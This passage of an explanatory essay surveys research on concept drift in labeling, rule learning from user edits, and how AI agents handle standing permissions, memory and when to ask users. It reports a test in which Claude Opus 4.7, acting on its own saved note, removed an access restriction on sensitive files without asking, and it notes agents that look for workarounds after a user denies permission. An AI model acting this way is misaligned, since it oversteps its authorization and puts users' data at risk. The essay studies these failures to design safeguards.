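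The researchers also trained a model for each person with and without the generated sentences. Adding them raised the F1 score for 16 of the 18 people and raised the average from 0.52 to 0.72. But the added sentences also gave the model more labels to learn from, so a fairer comparison would add the same number of ordinary sentences instead. The scores were measured against each person's own final labels, so they have the same weakness as the score for Agile Deliberation.

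People's comments while labeling are more direct evidence that they revised their concepts. One participant labeled a sentence "service", then added the "product" label after seeing variations of it, because some businesses, such as a doctor's office, sell a service as their product. Another realized that his idea of "service" should include comments about the staff.

Other people used their first label to decide the later ones. One participant labeled a generated sentence both "sad" and "fearful" because she had the original story in mind, and said she would probably have chosen only "sad" without it. A nearly identical example can therefore make someone reconsider an answer or lead them to repeat it. Researchers could find out which labels depend on the comparison by asking people to relabel some of the generated sentences later without the originals.

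### Learning rules from people's corrections

People can often fix a bad example more easily than they can explain what is wrong with it. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to help instructors check feedback that a language model wrote for programming students. When an instructor edits a message, the tool suggests a rule that would make the same change elsewhere.

The rules have to consider the student's program as well as the message. Before building the tool, Tang and colleagues watched ten instructors check feedback. In about 70% of 178 cases, the instructors worked with the student's program as well as the message, and the same message could be right for one student and wrong for another. Each rule in ValiAssist therefore has a "when" part and a "then" part. For example:

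- *When* the program has severe problems and the feedback doesn't mention office hours,
- *then* add an invitation to office hours.

A language model writes several possible rules. The system applies each one to the original message and suggests the rule whose result is closest to the instructor's edit. This can establish what the instructor changed, but not when they would want the same change again. For example, an instructor who deletes some code from a message may want to remove code from every message or only when it gives away the solution, and both rules would reproduce the edit perfectly.

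The instructor therefore needs to see what the rule does to other messages. ValiAssist highlights the text that triggered each part of a rule, and the instructor can mark examples that should or shouldn't count. This checking matters because, in a test of 240 cases, the suggested rules were right about whether a message needed changing only 68% of the time.

ValiAssist also compares each new rule with the rules the instructor has already accepted. It removes exact duplicates and warns the instructor if they try to accept a rule that conflicts with or refines an earlier one. For example, an instructor might start with "remove code examples" and later make an edit that suggests "replace the code example with pseudocode". The warning lets them decide whether they have changed their mind. With Agile Deliberation, a similar change could go unnoticed because the earlier decision exists only as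 a set of labels. ValiAssist has the same problem to a lesser extent because it compares rules only with other rules. If an instructor approved a message without making a rule, a new rule that contradicts that approval won't trigger a warning.

Sixteen instructors used both ValiAssist and a version in which they described their rules to a language model in ordinary English. The researchers checked a sample of 88 messages the instructors had approved. Messages approved with ValiAssist met 91% of the instructor's own criteria on average, compared with 57% for the other version. Instructors also revised or added to their criteria more often while checking messages with ValiAssist (an average of 2.75 times, compared with 0.44). One instructor wrote five criteria in the ordinary-English version, never went back to them, and kept accepting messages that broke most of them.

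The 91% figure measures whether messages followed the instructor's criteria, not whether they were the right criteria. An instructor could get a perfect score with one rule that almost any message would satisfy. Such loose rules probably don't explain the result, because instructors initially wrote roughly three criteria with each version, and those they wrote with ValiAssist covered more distinct aims.

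In a second task, the right answers didn't depend on the instructors' opinions. The researchers gave instructors criteria that picked out the wrong messages and asked them to fix the criteria. The corrected criteria classified about 77% of the test messages correctly with ValiAssist and 32% with the ordinary-English version. Guessing would get about 50%, but the original criteria had been chosen because they failed, and many instructors apparently couldn't repair the ones in ordinary English. This is good evidence that rules in separate parts are easier to fix. But the instructors knew something was wrong, whereas someone whose concept has changed may not realize that an old rule needs fixing.

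Five of the 16 instructors preferred to describe their criteria in words, which makes sense for someone who already knows what they want. Edits may help more when a person recognizes a problem but hasn't worked out the rule behind it.

### What people add and delete

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a tool for scoring text that generates the initial criteria for the user. A language model compares pairs of items, such as two student essays, and gives reasons for preferring one. Attune turns these reasons into a list of criteria and finds scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Users can then change the criteria, move an item to a different score, or describe a change in ordinary English.

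The researchers tested how well Attune follows instructions on items that experts had already scored. One set described 86 simulated patients in a mass emergency. Using scoring rules the researchers supplied, Attune gave 86% of the patients the same score as the experts, compared with 78% for a carefully optimized prompt. The experts' scores were already fixed, so nobody could raise the result by changing their mind. To learn how people develop their own criteria, the researchers also had eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation use the tool for 35 to 40 minutes each.

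Every expert added or deleted at least one criterion. Five added one or two, and five deleted between one and three. Deletions were rare when the experts first checked the list, but over the whole session they were about as common as additions.

People usually added a criterion because an item made them notice it was missing. For example, an emergency surgeon added age as a criterion because blood loss is more serious in children. Someone grading essays added criteria for grammatical errors and strong openings. People in the EvalGen study also added criteria for this reason.

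People mostly deleted criteria to tidy the list. One person deleted "Addresses Both Sides" because the list already had criteria for addressing positives and negatives. Another deleted a criterion about a legal clause because it applied to only one lease. Several people tried deleting a criterion and adding it back with a new definition, since they couldn't edit the definition. None of these examples shows someone giving up a standard they had held. The model wrote the original list, so people may never have held the criteria they deleted.

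After the first check, people rarely went back to the list of criteria. They spent more time changing how the criteria affected the scores. One person, for example, asked for less weight on the number of relevant examples and more on persuasive reasoning. The list may have stabilized quickly because Attune built it from the same items people were checking.

Some people also became confident in the list for a poor reason. They added a criterion, saw that no items met it, and took this as a sign that the list was complete. But if no essay in the collection contains a personal story, a criterion about personal stories isn't needed for these essays, and the list could still be missing something else the user cares about.

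Most of the experts also scored a few items themselves, usually when they came across scores they disagreed with. They used their own scores to check whether each change brought Attune closer to their judgment. This is sensible, but their own scores can become outdated too. People scored only three to eight items each, so one outdated score could lower the measured accuracy by 12 to 33 percentage points. A user might then reverse a good change because it seemed to make the results worse. It would be worth rechecking those few items after a major change to the criteria.

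## How should an agent treat a user's early answers?

When an AI agent acts on a user's outdated answer, it may delete a file or let a visitor into a building before the user notices anything wrong. This can do more damage than an outdated label that makes a classifier less accurate.

Suppose an agent manages a man's email. It finds an unopened advertisement from a shoe shop and asks whether to delete it. He replies, "Yes, always delete newsletters," and the agent saves this as an instruction. A month later, his daughter's school sends a newsletter with the deadline for a school trip. The instruction covers this email too, although he was thinking only of shoe shops when he gave it.

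The agent now treats the instruction as a *standing rule* and applies it to later cases without asking again. It kept the man's words but not the email that prompted them. If it had kept both, it could compare the school's news with the shoe advertisement and recognize that his answer may not cover both.

### "Allow always"

The clearest standing rules come from permission buttons. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" saves the approval as a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends, and some prompts offer only a one-time approval.

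A rule of this kind lists what the agent may do, but not why the user agreed. While a project contains only made-up data, a developer might allow the agent to run a command that resets the database. A year later, the same command might erase real customers' records, and the agent would run it without asking.

Agents can also write rules for themselves. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that save notes after harmless tasks and then apply them too widely. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had a note from an earlier task in which it had deleted a scratch file. The note led it to remove, without asking, a step that restricted who could open sensitive case files. It acted unsafely in all ten trials with the note. A language model can apply a note to almost any action, whereas an approval in a settings file covers only the actions it lists.

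### Finding edge cases before a rule takes effect

One way to avoid such surprises is to look for edge cases while the user is still writing the rule. *Sketch-Based Access Control* (Monteiro and Das, 2026) describes a tool for deciding who may use which devices, and when. In one example, a woman wants her elderly father's caregiver to be able to open his door, but only during planned visits. With most smart locks, she can give the caregiver permanent access, refuse access, or grant it herself for each visit. With this tool, she could draw what she wants, and a language model would turn the drawing into rules.

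They first tried an early version with 14 people in a simulated office full of cameras, microphones and badge readers. People had trouble deciding what they wanted as well as expressing it. Cards describing what the devices could do, and how someone might misuse them, helped people notice concerns they had overlooked, such as what a thermostat reveals about them. The finished tool has three stages:

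1. *Specify.* The user draws people, devices and the connections between them. Cards remind the user to consider who needs access, to what, for which actions and when.
2. *Analyze.* A language model turns the drawing into rules and points out risks, ambiguities and conflicts. The user can reply in conversation, edit a rule or change the drawing.
3. *Test.* The tool presents short scenarios, such as a guest trying to open the front camera at 11 p.m., and shows whether the rules would allow it. The user can confirm the result or revise the rules.

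To write the scenarios, a language model lists values that are just inside a rule, just outside it, clearly outside it, or hard to classify. For a rule that gives guests Wi-Fi until 9 p.m., these might include 8:59, 9:01 and midnight. A program then picks combinations of these values that are close to a boundary, might make two rules conflict, or differ from the scenarios it has already picked.

Another 14 people tested the finished tool for about an hour each. They chose situations from their own lives, with at most two devices and two groups of people, and wrote down their preferences before starting. Eleven drew people, actions or conditions they hadn't written down. The table shows some of the later revisions.

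| Original rule | Revised rule | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Guests" have access | Only friends on an approved list have access | A scenario in which a friend of a friend wanted access |
| Access for "12 hours" | Access from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays | A scenario that depended on the starting time |
| No guest Wi-Fi outside set hours | The host can approve exceptions | A guest who needed Wi-Fi one minute early |
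| Only the owner can use the speaker | An office-mate can play audio, but only the owner can change settings | A question during the Analyze stage |

In the first case, the participant's "guests" became "friends" and then "explicitly listed/approved friends". As with the lion, the original word didn't settle how to treat a friend of a friend. In the "12 hours" revision, the participant may only have completed the wording of a rule they already understood. The speaker's owner, by contrast, reversed a decision by letting someone else use the speaker.

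The two most common kinds of revision were making a time or condition more precise and splitting a broad action such as "access" into several specific ones. Ten people did each. Five people changed a basic preference or discovered a new one.

Scenarios can also confirm a rule. Five of the 14 participants changed nothing during the Test stage because the scenarios matched what they had intended. Others saw a risk and accepted it. An agent can therefore ask people about edge cases without pushing all of them to revise their rules.

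On average, participants rated their final rules 4.71 out of 5 for reflecting what they wanted. When they wrote down their preferences again from memory, many of the revisions were still there. Monteiro and Das take this as evidence that the tool, rather than chance differences in how people expressed themselves, caused the changes. But people wrote the second version in the same session, and no comparison group wrote their preferences twice without the tool. The rules also didn't control any real devices, so nobody could discover a mistake by being locked out.

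### Memory with evidence, scope and status

Most agents learn about a user gradually, and few users will spend an hour testing their rules. A memory system saves information from earlier conversations and gives the model whatever seems relevant to a new request, but the agent may not act on it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents using a memory system called Mem0 violated 57.5% of the user preferences that applied.

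HabitusMem is a memory system designed for preferences that change. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a small language model to read a user's history and write records with four fields:

- the claim, such as "likes spicy food"
- the evidence, meaning the messages that support it
- the scope, such as "always" or "this delivery only"
- the status, which is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the agent to stop using it.

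A larger model then uses these records to answer a question or carry out a task. The small model writes new records from the original messages whenever the history or the request changes, so an early misreading needn't be permanent. But the small model can read only part of a long history, and may miss the message in which the user changed their mind.

Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two large models. One test had 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what would suit a user. The other had 771 tasks, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, and each agent attempted every task four times.

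| Information given to the agent | Questions answered correctly | Tasks completed in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem | 53.7% and 48.4% | 13.1% and 12.8% |
| Best of five other memory systems | 48.9% and 43.8% | 10.0% and 9.3% |
| Full history | 56.9% and 52.7% | 13.0% and 11.0% |

*(The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3.5 and the second is for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.)*

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems, but its evidence, scope and status fields explain little of the advantage. A version trained to write plain notes scored only 1.3 and 1.9 points lower on the questions. With plain notes, the agents completed more tasks in all four attempts (17.3% and 13.6%).

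A smaller experiment shows why good records may not be enough. For each of ten topics, Lu and colleagues wrote a short history in which the user withdrew a preference. HabitusMem recorded the withdrawal all ten times, but one agent answered correctly only once and the other only twice. When a new preference had replaced the old one, each agent answered correctly nine times.

If the man withdraws "delete newsletters", marking the rule "retracted" may not stop the agent from following it. It would be safer to enforce firm limits with an ordinary program that checks each action and blocks those the user has ruled out. TellOnce partly does this by preparing reusable checks for corrections that a program can reliably verify.

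### Detecting a shift from behavior

Users don't always announce that their preferences have changed. PAMU, which Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025) present in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, tries to detect changes by comparing two averages. One covers only the last few turns of a conversation. The other reaches further back and changes slowly:

new long-run average = *β* × old long-run average + (1 − *β*) × latest value.

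PAMU tracks five features of style: tone, length, emotion, formality and how much information each reply contains. In one conversation, the length scores over five turns were 0.18, 0.16, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.69, where higher means longer. If the short average covers two turns and *β* is 0.9, then by the fourth turn the short average is 0.58 and the long-run average is 0.26. PAMU compares this gap with how much the averages normally vary. If the gap is large enough, PAMU changes the style instructions it gives the language model.

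Sun and colleagues added PAMU to several memory systems and tested them on questions about long conversations. F1 scores rose by 2.1 to 7.3 points out of 100 on questions about time and changed little on other questions. The models were small and are now old, and the questions were about facts in the conversations rather than changes in the user's preferences.

Only one scripted conversation directly tested whether PAMU could detect a change in what the user wanted. The user asked for something funny, then said, "Actually, I have a serious task now," and asked for a detailed explanation of quantum computing. Human judges rated how well the reply matched what the user wanted at 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU and 2.2 without it. But the user had announced the change, and someone who wants a joke and then a serious explanation may have had both preferences all along.

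Averages are also a poor way to find edge cases. A conversation provides a new length score at every turn, but a school newsletter may arrive once a month. If the man has approved 30 deletions and wants to keep one email, the average still strongly favors deletion.

### Why scripted changes are a different problem

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on user preferences that change several times. One invented user loves intense hiking, avoids it after an injury, and later enjoys light walks. The agent has to infer these changes from a long history of conversations on many topics and choose the best of four answers to a question.

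Across eight models, agents with an existing memory system got an average of 47.3% of the questions right, where guessing would get 25%. They got every question right for 40.0% of the preferences tested. Xu and colleagues then added EvoMem, which records each revision the agent makes to its memory, including the old and new versions, the reason, the evidence and the time. The averages rose to 49.0% and 43.2%.

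In a more detailed analysis, EvoMem raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.7% on questions about how a preference had developed. On questions about conflicting preferences, accuracy fell from 29.5% to 28.6%, a difference of about one question. A record of changes therefore seems to help an agent follow how a preference developed, but not decide which of two conflicting preferences should apply.

These benchmarks script changes in what the user wants. Their writers know that the hiker got injured and what the hiker prefers now, so they can mark an answer right or wrong. When the school newsletter arrives, the man's preferences haven't changed in this way. He may never have considered whether "newsletters" included the school's, so the answer may not be in his history, however well the agent remembers it.

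The best response may then be to ask the user, but an agent can't score points on a multiple-choice test by asking. A better test would reward the agent for acting when the user's earlier answers settle a case and for asking when they don't. Real users would have to supply the answers, because a scripted user's answers are decided in advance.

### A correction is evidence until someone approves a rule

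Even when the user answers, the agent has to decide how broadly to apply the answer. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, Castle and Rubeck (2026) propose a strict procedure for coding agents that learn an organization's policies from corrections. Under it, a correction is "evidence, not policy" until an authorized person approves it. The "sketch" in the title is a document containing the current rules.

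When the agent's program produces a wrong result, a reviewer first checks whether the document already has a correct rule for the case. If it does, the program has broken that rule, which Castle and Rubeck call a *regression*, and the agent fixes the program without changing the document. If the rule is missing or mistaken, the case is a possible *counterexample*. The agent revises the document only after the authorized person approves the corrected result and a new rule.

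Suppose the email agent mistakes a bank statement for a newsletter and deletes it. The man doesn't need to change his instruction, but the agent needs to get better at recognizing newsletters. If the agent deletes the school's newsletter, it has followed his instruction correctly, and the instruction needs to change. An agent would collect needless exceptions if it treated both corrections as new rules, and it would never revise the instruction if it treated both as its own mistakes.

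Castle and Rubeck also limit an approval to the minimum general rule that the correction requires, which leaves neighboring questions open. If the man says to keep the school's newsletter, he hasn't decided what to do about the tennis club's. The agent must still judge whether the minimum rule covers this newsletter alone or everything from the school, so it should show him the rule before saving it.

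One test of the method used a made-up program that recommends cat breeds. One owner wanted a large, fluffy, affectionate cat but had an allergy. The program recommended a Persian, which matched the owner's wishes. The approved answer was a Siberian, which the program's invented data listed as suitable for the allergy. The correction led to a general rule that preferences never override a firm requirement.

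Eight of 14 prepared cases led to new rules. Castle and Rubeck then compared three versions of the program on 21 cases that the model hadn't seen:

| How the agent made the program | Cases correct |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original rules and the corrected examples | 14 of 21 |
| Rebuilt from the revised rules | 17 of 21 |
| Repaired after each correction, with the rules revised each time | 16 of 21 |

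Writing down the rule behind a correction did slightly better in this comparison, but the gap was only three cases, and the experiment used one model and one order of cases. In a separate run, a model that received the complete rules at the start got all 21 cases right, so someone who already knows their rules should write them down at the start.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) seems to point the other way, since agents did better when they stored records of what had happened and worked out new guidance for each task than when they stored rules they had inferred. Agents with faulty rules acted on them, then inferred the same rules again from those actions. The difference may be that those agents relied on their own inferences, while Castle and Rubeck require a person to approve each rule. In either case, the agent should keep the original examples so that someone can check the rule against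 them.

### What to store with an answer

The email agent could avoid much of this trouble by recording the man's answer along with the case, his reason, the scope and the date. Suppose it asks why he wants to delete the advertisement, and he says he never reads emails from shops. The table shows the resulting record and the one the agent adds after asking about the school newsletter.

| | First record | Second record |
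|---|---|---|
| Case | Unopened advertisement from a shoe shop | School newsletter with a trip deadline |
| Answer | Delete | Keep |
| Reason | "I never read emails from shops" | "I need the dates" |
| Scope | Advertisements from shops | Emails from the school |
| Date | March 3 | April 7 |

The first record's scope is narrower than his original words, "always delete newsletters". The agent should keep those words too, but treat them as a clue to what he might want in other cases. Here is how it could use the records:

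- *March 10: the shoe shop sends another advertisement.* The case and the reason both match, so the agent deletes it.
- *March 20: the shoe shop sends a notice about a refund.* The sender is the same, but the email isn't an advertisement and he may need it. The agent keeps it and asks.
- *April 7: the school newsletter arrives.* The first record doesn't cover it, so the agent asks and adds the second record. It then checks whether it has deleted anything from the school since March 3.
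- *May 2: the school advertises its online uniform shop.* The email fits both records, which give opposite answers, so the agent asks which one should apply.

The agent shouldn't overwrite the first record in April, because that record is still correct for shoe advertisements. If the man later says the school sends too much email, the agent can also use the second record to see which dates he was worried about missing.

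This takes more effort than saving a single instruction, and a reason can be wrong or incomplete. The man might say he never reads emails from shops and then remember the wine merchant whose offers he enjoys. But the agent can compare a reason with a new case, which it can't do with a bare "yes".

### When to ask again

The refund and the school newsletter are new kinds of case. To find others, the agent could use the method from *Agile Deliberation* and assume that the user disagrees with the planned action, then look for a plausible reason why. For the school newsletter, an obvious reason is that parents need to know what their children's school is doing. For the tenth shoe advertisement, there may be no good reason.

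The agent should also ask before costly or irreversible actions, even when it is fairly confident. If *p* is the chance that the user would object, *L* is the cost of a mistake and *a* is the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *a*.

Suppose a question takes the man ten seconds to answer. If there is a 5% chance that he wants a particular advertisement, and losing it would waste a minute of his time, the expected loss from deleting it is three seconds, so the agent shouldn't ask. If there is only a 1% chance that an email contains something important, but losing it would waste three hours, the expected loss is 108 seconds, so the agent should ask. These figures are rough guesses, but rough guesses are often good enough to decide whether to ask.

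The agent can also make mistakes less harmful. If it moves emails to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, the man can recover anything he needs, and the agent can ask fewer questions.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose agents can, by default, edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. They must also ask before changing files elsewhere, because some of those files control the agent's own permissions. Users can still choose a mode in which the agent never asks.

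The third reason to ask is that two answers conflict, as with the school's uniform shop. The later answer doesn't automatically take precedence, and the tests for comparing early and late answers apply here too. The agent should show the man both earlier emails along with the new one, since he may not remember what he was deciding about in March.

An agent that asks only in these three situations could still miss a change. As with the purchase limit, an outdated answer can look consistent if the agent never asks questions it thinks it can already answer. A short monthly review would help. The agent could list its standing rules with a few recent examples of each, and the man could correct any that no longer fit.

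### Too many questions, or too few

It isn't safe for an agent to ask about everything either, because people stop reading the questions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The paper therefore warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as proof that a user wants the same decision in future.

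Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, and the user would object to two of them. If the agent asks about all 100, and the tired user catches only half of the bad actions, one gets through each day. If it asks about only ten, including both bad ones, and the user catches 90% of the bad actions, one gets through every five days on average. Asking fewer questions is safer in this case, provided that the agent can pick ten actions that include both bad ones.

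Letting people write their own rules doesn't remove the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which participants set rules for an agent in advance. They chose "ask" for most of the rules, but when the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Some may have reconsidered after seeing the particular case, as the speaker's owner did, while others may have been less careful in the middle of a task than when they wrote the rules. The agent can't tell which happened from the approval alone.

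The opposite danger is that an agent stops asking because it guesses the user has changed their mind. Suppose the man has told it never to delete anything from his bank, and then deletes 20 of the bank's emails himself. An agent that followed his recent behavior might conclude that the limit no longer applies. But he may have read each email before deleting it, which is what the limit was meant to let him do.

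One of these mistakes is easier to correct than the other. If the agent keeps a limit that the man no longer wants, he will probably notice and can change it with one sentence. If it drops a limit that he still wants, he may not find out until he needs a missing email. Uncertain evidence of a change can therefore be a good reason to ask, but the agent shouldn't loosen a firm limit until the man explicitly agrees. If he says no, it shouldn't keep asking, since he might eventually say yes just to stop the questions.

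When a user refuses an action, the agent should also avoid other ways of causing the result the user wanted to prevent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. If the man won't let the agent delete the bank's emails, it shouldn't create a filter that deletes them when they arrive.

Keeping to a limit can also do harm, especially if the user is unavailable. If the man's mailbox is full and he is on a long flight, an agent that refuses to remove anything could make him miss new messages. The agent could copy the largest old emails to another storage folder he has already approved, check that the copies open, and wait for his answer before deleting the originals. If the mailbox is still full, the agent should tell him as soon as he lands.
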